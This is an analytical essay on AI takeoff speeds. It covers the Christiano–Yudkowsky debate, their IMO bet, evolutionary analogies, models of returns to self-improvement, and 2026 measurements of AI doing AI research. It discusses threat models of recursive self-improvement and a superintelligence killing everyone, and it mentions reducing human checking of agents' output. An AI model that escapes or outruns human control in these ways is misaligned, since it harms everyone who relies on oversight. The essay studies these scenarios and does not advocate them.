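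They agreed that the difference was between "innovation" and "industry". Christiano argued that innovations start small and become industries as they grow, so by the time one matters, its progress is fairly predictable. He saw deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as a typical case. Yudkowsky said he expected advanced AI to be different from other technologies, and that otherwise he would worry about it no more than about nuclear weapons or viruses. On that view, a base rate from past technology is weak evidence, and the argument has to be about what is special about intelligence. Christiano thought anyone who expects such an exception should be able to name some earlier sign of it.

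### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky found a prediction they disagreed on in the comments under their debate in November 2021. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be surprised if an AI met the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Christiano first put the chance of this at about 1%, and at under 4% by the end of 2025. Another commenter pointed out that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave it about an 8% chance by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky answered that his figure was at least 16%. Christiano then looked through ten years of olympiad papers, realized that four correct answers out of six earned a gold more often than he had remembered, and raised his figure to 8%.

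Christiano published the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in early 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. For Yudkowsky to win, an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025 had to be able to win gold that year under the contest's time limits. An existing public challenge also required the developers to release the system openly before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky rejected that condition as a foolish obstacle and bet only that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano did not care about open release either. He put the chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four years' contests below 4%.

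In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that experimental language models had each solved the same five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), just enough for gold. One reader thought this did not yet meet the terms of Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet, while another thought it satisfied Yudkowsky's wording. A prediction market on the question rose to 93%. According to a later comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the market then resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

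How much the result favors one man over the other depends on the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Yudkowsky gave an AI gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, a ratio of 2, or one *bit*, the unit for a factor of two. Someone who had trusted both men equally should now favor Yudkowsky by two to one, if this bet were the only evidence. Had no AI won gold, the ratio would have been 92% to 84%, or about 1.1, which is 0.13 bits in Christiano's favor. He would have needed between seven and eight such results to offset one gold medal.

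Christiano had written in advance that a loss would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He planned a somewhat smaller change if the winning systems could not solve the hardest problem. They could not, so his more specific prediction was correct even though he lost the main bet. He also doubted that the bet tested his central claims, because few people had invested in theorem proving and there was little trend to extrapolate. He was also uneasy that many deep learning researchers would probably have given a probability above 16%, which makes the win less distinctive as evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

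Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little new ability. An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. A coach of the American team rated the difficulty of the five problems that the models solved in 2025 between 5 and 25, and the one they missed at 50. DeepMind's AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024. Epoch AI thought the models had mainly shown reliability, since each had a single attempt and made no logical error. Christiano had worried about the luck of an easy year like this, because an AI had four chances at gold and needed only one such year.

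But this doesn't reduce Yudkowsky's credit by much. Epoch AI compared the models with what other systems could do a few months earlier, whereas Christiano and Yudkowsky were forecasting from 2021. If the ability already existed before the contest, progress since 2021 had been even faster than the contest result suggested.

### Moving through the human range

Christiano had also predicted that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks. He thought Yudkowsky's view implied that AI would go quickly from much worse than humans to much better.

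Mathematics is a hard test of this. In early 2022 an OpenAI program could solve many problems from American school contests and two from past olympiads. AlphaProof solved four of the six olympiad problems in 2024, and language models solved five in 2025. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 research problems, as Retraction Watch (2026) reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859.

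AI therefore took 28 months to go from solving four olympiad problems to solving a problem that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years. That is slow compared with a foom lasting hours or weeks, and the intermediate stages were visible. Christiano had suggested that once AI matched human output, it would take about a year to become twice as impactful, and two or three years is on that scale. But his odds on the olympiad show that he did not expect such rapid progress in mathematics. The progress was also uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on about 9% of them.

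Progress looks steadier on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record. This beat the earlier trend, but five points is only about four months of progress at the old rate. A substantial jump in AI Impacts' sense would be about 140 points. Within days, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

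Yudkowsky's side had already objected to this kind of evidence in 2021. In the comments on Yudkowsky and Christiano's discussion, Matthew Barnett plotted how well language models predicted text and found that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of trend. The writer Gwern replied that no one had been able to tell from the trend line which abilities would appear at which score. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that people want to know when humans will land on the moon, and that they can't predict this from a smooth trend in brain size. Christiano answered that he was happy to forecast revenue and performance on particular tasks as well, and that Yudkowsky offered no better measure.

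The index leaves out a good deal. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) graded six models by hand on tasks from its own research. None met the standard it expects of employees on any task, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although their index scores are nearly equal. AI performance on much of this open-ended work is still within the human range, as Christiano expected. But a forecaster with only the index could not have told which model would do the work better, and would have as much trouble predicting when a model will be able to take over AI research.

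## Human evolution and self-improving AI

Yudkowsky's main evidence that intelligence differs from other technologies is the human species. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) points out that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains. They are about four times as large, with a bigger prefrontal cortex and presumably many small adjustments, but the overall anatomy has hardly changed. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species, too few for evolution to build a complicated new organ. Yet only humans have mathematics, spaceships and nuclear weapons.

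Alexander adds in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees also multiplied the number of neurons by about four, with little effect. If AI is similar, developers could enlarge their systems several times with modest results, then enlarge them once more and get something that can take over the world.

Christiano replies that evolution was selecting for fitness, roughly the number of surviving descendants, rather than for technology. A chimpanzee's fitness depends very little on designing tools or building up knowledge, so there was hardly any pressure to find simple changes that might have made chimpanzees much better at both. Evolution also doesn't select for skills that only distant descendants will need, and it acts on individuals, who gain almost nothing by teaching the next generation. Alexander compares this to a company that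 keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department, so its sales leap overnight when it finally hires salespeople. AI developers select for usefulness all the time, so Christiano expects them to find the simple changes early.

Yudkowsky answers that nothing selected humans for usefulness either. Evolution shaped their brains for chipping hand axes, carrying water and outwitting one another, yet the same brains turned out to be able to build a nuclear plant, which takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy that no ancestor had practised. So human evolution still shows that a fairly small change in design can produce very general ability. He grants that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim at generality, and that systems like GPT-3 already covered many subjects shallowly. Christiano's reply weakens the analogy, but it doesn't show that AI progress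 will be gradual.

Richard Ngo, who later debated Yudkowsky, examined Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He separated two claims in it. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had always selected for the ability to accumulate culture. The second is that developers, unlike evolution, will continually pursue whatever makes AI more capable. Ngo asked whether simple changes to chimpanzees would have made them much better at culture, and whether developers will pursue every simple and powerful change to their systems.

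The claim about developers is more doubtful. A company can want a useful system and still not know which change would produce it. If an ability is useful only in combination with several others, the company's incentive to develop it is as weak as the selection pressure for culture was. A defender of Christiano can answer that companies need not be better optimizers than evolution, because they are at least trying to build useful systems. That makes long-neglected opportunities less likely but doesn't rule them out.

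In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope objects to the whole comparison between human evolution and AI training. He is replying to the argument that evolution, a slow process, built brains that learn far faster than it does, and that AI training might likewise create a fast learner inside an AI. Pope attributes much of the human jump to culture, which let people keep what earlier generations had learned. Before culture, nearly all of an animal's learning died with it. Training already stores what an AI learns directly in the network, so he thinks AI has no comparable bottleneck to remove. Yudkowsky raised a similar question in 2013, when he asked how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees was a one-time gain from accumulating knowledge.

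Alexander also tried to estimate the timing of AI progress from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees split about 7 million years ago. If the relevant part of evolution began 500 million years ago, the time since the split is 1.4% of the total. AI research began in about 1955, and 1.4% of the 71 years since then is about one year. At that rate, AI would go from chimpanzee level to human level in a year, which would count as a fast takeoff if a chimpanzee-level AI had little effect on the economy.

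Alexander calls the comparison forced, and the result depends on an arbitrary starting point. Counting from the first life, about 3.7 billion years ago, shortens the year to seven weeks. Counting from the first primates, about 60 million years ago, stretches it to eight years. There is also no reason to think each stage takes the same share of the total time in engineering as in natural selection.

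### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky wrote *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* to get beyond such analogies. He asked about the *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, meaning how much additional ability a system gains by putting its present ability into improving itself. He described three possibilities:

- **Fizzle.** Each gain takes exponentially more effort than the last. If 1,000 units of work bring a gain of ln(1,000), or 6.91, reinvesting that gain raises the total only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
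- **Combustion.** Returns are just high enough to sustain growth, as in the world economy. AI gradually raises the growth rate, and many firms and systems share in the progress. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
- **Explosion.** Returns are large and come quickly, because the AI can rewrite its own software or rent more computers without waiting for new factories.

Yudkowsky argued for an intelligence explosion mainly from the evolution of hominids, meaning humans and their extinct relatives. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If intelligence had become ten times harder to improve at each stage, the later interval should have been much longer. Brains also grew only about fourfold over the whole period, which counts against the idea that steady gains in intelligence always require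 exponentially more hardware.

A skeptic can object that these species are arbitrary markers, and that selection for intelligence may have become far stronger over time. Yudkowsky answers with two standard results from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so in a population of *N*. In a population of 500,000, reducing the advantage from 3% to 0.3% lowers the probability from 6% to 0.6% and increases the time from 875 generations to 8,750. So if each improvement to the brain had been worth much less than the one before, the brain would almost have stopped evolving.

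Human evolution provides a good argument against steeply diminishing returns up to the human level, but the argument measures returns in descendants. A slight advantage in outwitting rivals or attracting mates can bring many more descendants without a matching gain in the ability to do science. Yudkowsky accepts that sexual selection could inflate the measured returns this way. The fossil record also ends at the human level, so it can't show how difficult the next improvement is. Yudkowsky replies that there is no known reason for the difficulty to rise sharply at that level.

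Computer chess seems to fit the fizzle better. Each further move a program looks ahead multiplies the computing it needs, because every position allows many moves. This limits what extra hardware can do for a given search method, but a better method can do the same work with less hardware. Yudkowsky used chess to argue that human minds are inefficient. The chess program Deep Rybka, running at 2.8 billion operations a second, could beat the former world champion Garry Kasparov, whose brain had something like 100 trillion processing elements. If people use their brains as inefficiently in science, better software has a lot of room to improve on them. But chess is an unusually well-defined problem, so it may exaggerate how inefficient people are.

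His third case is Moore's law, the trend for computing power to double about every 18 months. Human researchers sustained that pace while their brains stayed the same. If the researchers were programs running on the chips they designed, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9, and the one after that 4.5, so the whole series would finish within 36 months. He offered this as an illustration, since new chips require factories and he expected better algorithms to matter more than speed. As in 2008, he concluded that a self-improving mind will either get stuck or improve rapidly, with only a narrow range of minds in between improving slowly and steadily.

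### How long the early stage lasts

Christiano disputes the narrow range. He argues that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, just as slightly worse versions of other technologies come first. Yudkowsky answered with a comparison to nuclear reactors, where a tiny change in the multiplication factor *k* can determine whether a chain reaction dies out or keeps growing. This factor is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons and *k* is 0.999, about 368 remain after 1,000 generations, and the chain has almost certainly died out after 10,000. If *k* is 1.001, there are about 2,700 neutrons after 1,000 generations and 22 million after 10,000, and in this simple model the number keeps growing without limit.

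How fast a chain reaction grows depends on more than *k*. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that appear after a delay. If the other neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Christiano can therefore accept that self-improvement has a threshold and still expect growth beyond it to take years.

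The reactor's neutron count also gave some warning that the threshold was near. Below the threshold, the reactor multiplies a steady source of neutrons by 1/(1 − *k*), which is 10 at *k* = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Enrico Fermi's team watched the count climb and level off each time they pulled the control rod out a little further. But they understood the physics well enough to know where the threshold was, and Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that nobody understands minds that well.

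Alexander doubts that the comparison fits AI at all, because AI has no equivalent of neutrons being lost. An AI that improves its software keeps the improvement, even if later ones are harder to find and progress slows.

Christiano also expects runaway growth, but by a smooth route. Suppose AI research doubles in speed after 12 months, again after another 6, again after another 3, and so on. The intervals add up to 12/(1 − ½) = 24 months, and a smooth curve through these points gives a speed of 24/(24 − *t*) times the original after *t* months. The speed rises continuously, but most of the acceleration comes at the end. Research is only twice as fast as at the start after 12 months, and eight times as fast after 21. In the last three months the curve passes every finite value, though physical limits would stop real growth well before that.

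This is the same mathematics as Yudkowsky's version of Moore's law, with a first interval of 12 months instead of 18. The two men disagree about how long the early stage lasts. If the first doubling takes 12 days, the whole series takes 24 days and is still continuous. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano was quietly reading "before" as five years before when it could mean five days. He suggested a month, or perhaps an hour, because the 10,000 years in which people went from slowly improving their thinking to building crude AI were a very short time by evolution's standards. On Alexander's scaling, those 10,000 years come to about 12 hours, though this figure is no better as evidence than Alexander's one year.

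Alexander thinks Yudkowsky has more to prove. Codex was already making AI research a little easier in 2021, and superintelligence was plainly not a few days away. A sudden takeoff from there would require a long stretch in which better systems bring almost no further benefit, followed by a system that brings an enormous benefit.

### Can software progress sustain itself?

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a model that calculates how long the early stage lasts. He measured takeoff from when AI could do 20% of the world's cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of it. In the model, spending, better chips and better algorithms drive progress, and AI speeds up research as it takes over more tasks. His median estimate was about three years, with substantial chances of less than one year and more than ten.

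Later work has concentrated on software. Chip factories take years to build, so a very fast takeoff probably requires AI to keep improving while the supply of computing power is fixed. Economists summarize the prospects with a *returns parameter*, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles. If AI does all the research and its speed rises in proportion to the software's efficiency, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

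| *r* | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Total for all later doublings and the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12, 34, 96, 272 | no limit |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | about 9 years |
| 3.6 | 12, 7.3, 4.4, 2.7 | about 2½ years |
| no diminishing returns | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 2 years |

If the value is below 1, progress continues but slows down. At exactly 1, progress is exponential, and above 1 it accelerates until the software approaches its limits or something else runs short. A value slightly above 1 would be enough for a runaway process in principle, but the process could still take years.

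In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, with a median of about 1.2. They thought that full automation of AI research would probably produce more than three years of progress in one year, and gave about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. Their range extends well below and above 1, so it was unclear from the data whether progress could sustain itself.

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied spending at four AI companies to find out whether more researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. In one version of their analysis, more researchers could make up for it quite easily. But when they accounted for the growing size of the leading experiments, more researchers could hardly make up for it at all, in which case AIs doing research with a fixed supply of chips would soon be held back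 by that shortage.

Estimates from 2026 still differ widely on how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to progress twice as fast. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the author guesses about five times and thinks that a model by the forecasting group AI Futures Project implies about eight. Anthropic's estimate was roughly 40. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, working ten times faster would make AI progress 2.7 times as fast on Redwood's figure and 1.5 times as fast on Anthropic's.

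An explosion in software would not immediately transform the economy either. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up such a transformation but might not cause one on its own. So software could take off very fast while Christiano's output test showed little change.

### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised Claude's work at this early stage. Anthropic used ratings from its own models to decide who had led the work, so the estimate depends on an AI's judgment of what counts as leading. It also covers only one company, which uses AI unusually heavily.

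Christiano's side can point out that AI now does a substantial minority of the research but can't do all of it. Yudkowsky's theory left little room for such systems. Yudkowsky's side can answer that the share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so the intermediate stage may be short. Two data points are too few to determine how the share will grow. A straight line through them reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve passes 90% in early 2027. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of the research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of the year.

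A steady rise in AI's share of research work can also make research speed up suddenly. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. This is compatible with Christiano's picture, in which each breakthrough takes less human labor than the last. But if AI takes over the last 10% of the work as quickly as it took over the first 26%, the change in speed will look very much like what Yudkowsky predicted.

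People still limit the pace at Anthropic. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The company could remove part of this bottleneck by checking less of the agents' output.

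METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure AI's effect on progress at Anthropic. Its researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

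The result still surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The result also provides a rough test of the models. If the pace doubled in the year to October 2026, it would double again by April 2027 and once more by July on the path with intervals of 12, 6 and 3 months. With *r* at 1.2, the next doubling would take nearly 11 months, even if AI were already doing all the research.

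Yudkowsky now relies less on speed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, he and Nate Soares argue that the outcome of building superintelligence is much easier to predict than the route to it. They think that AI automating AI research could make the route very short, but their argument requires only that AI eventually becomes able to kill everyone, and that the methods for controlling it must then work on the first try, because nobody will be left to correct a mistake. A takeoff with several years of visible acceleration would contradict the three seconds he described in 2021, but it would answer the book's argument only if researchers used those years to find methods that keep working on much stronger systems.
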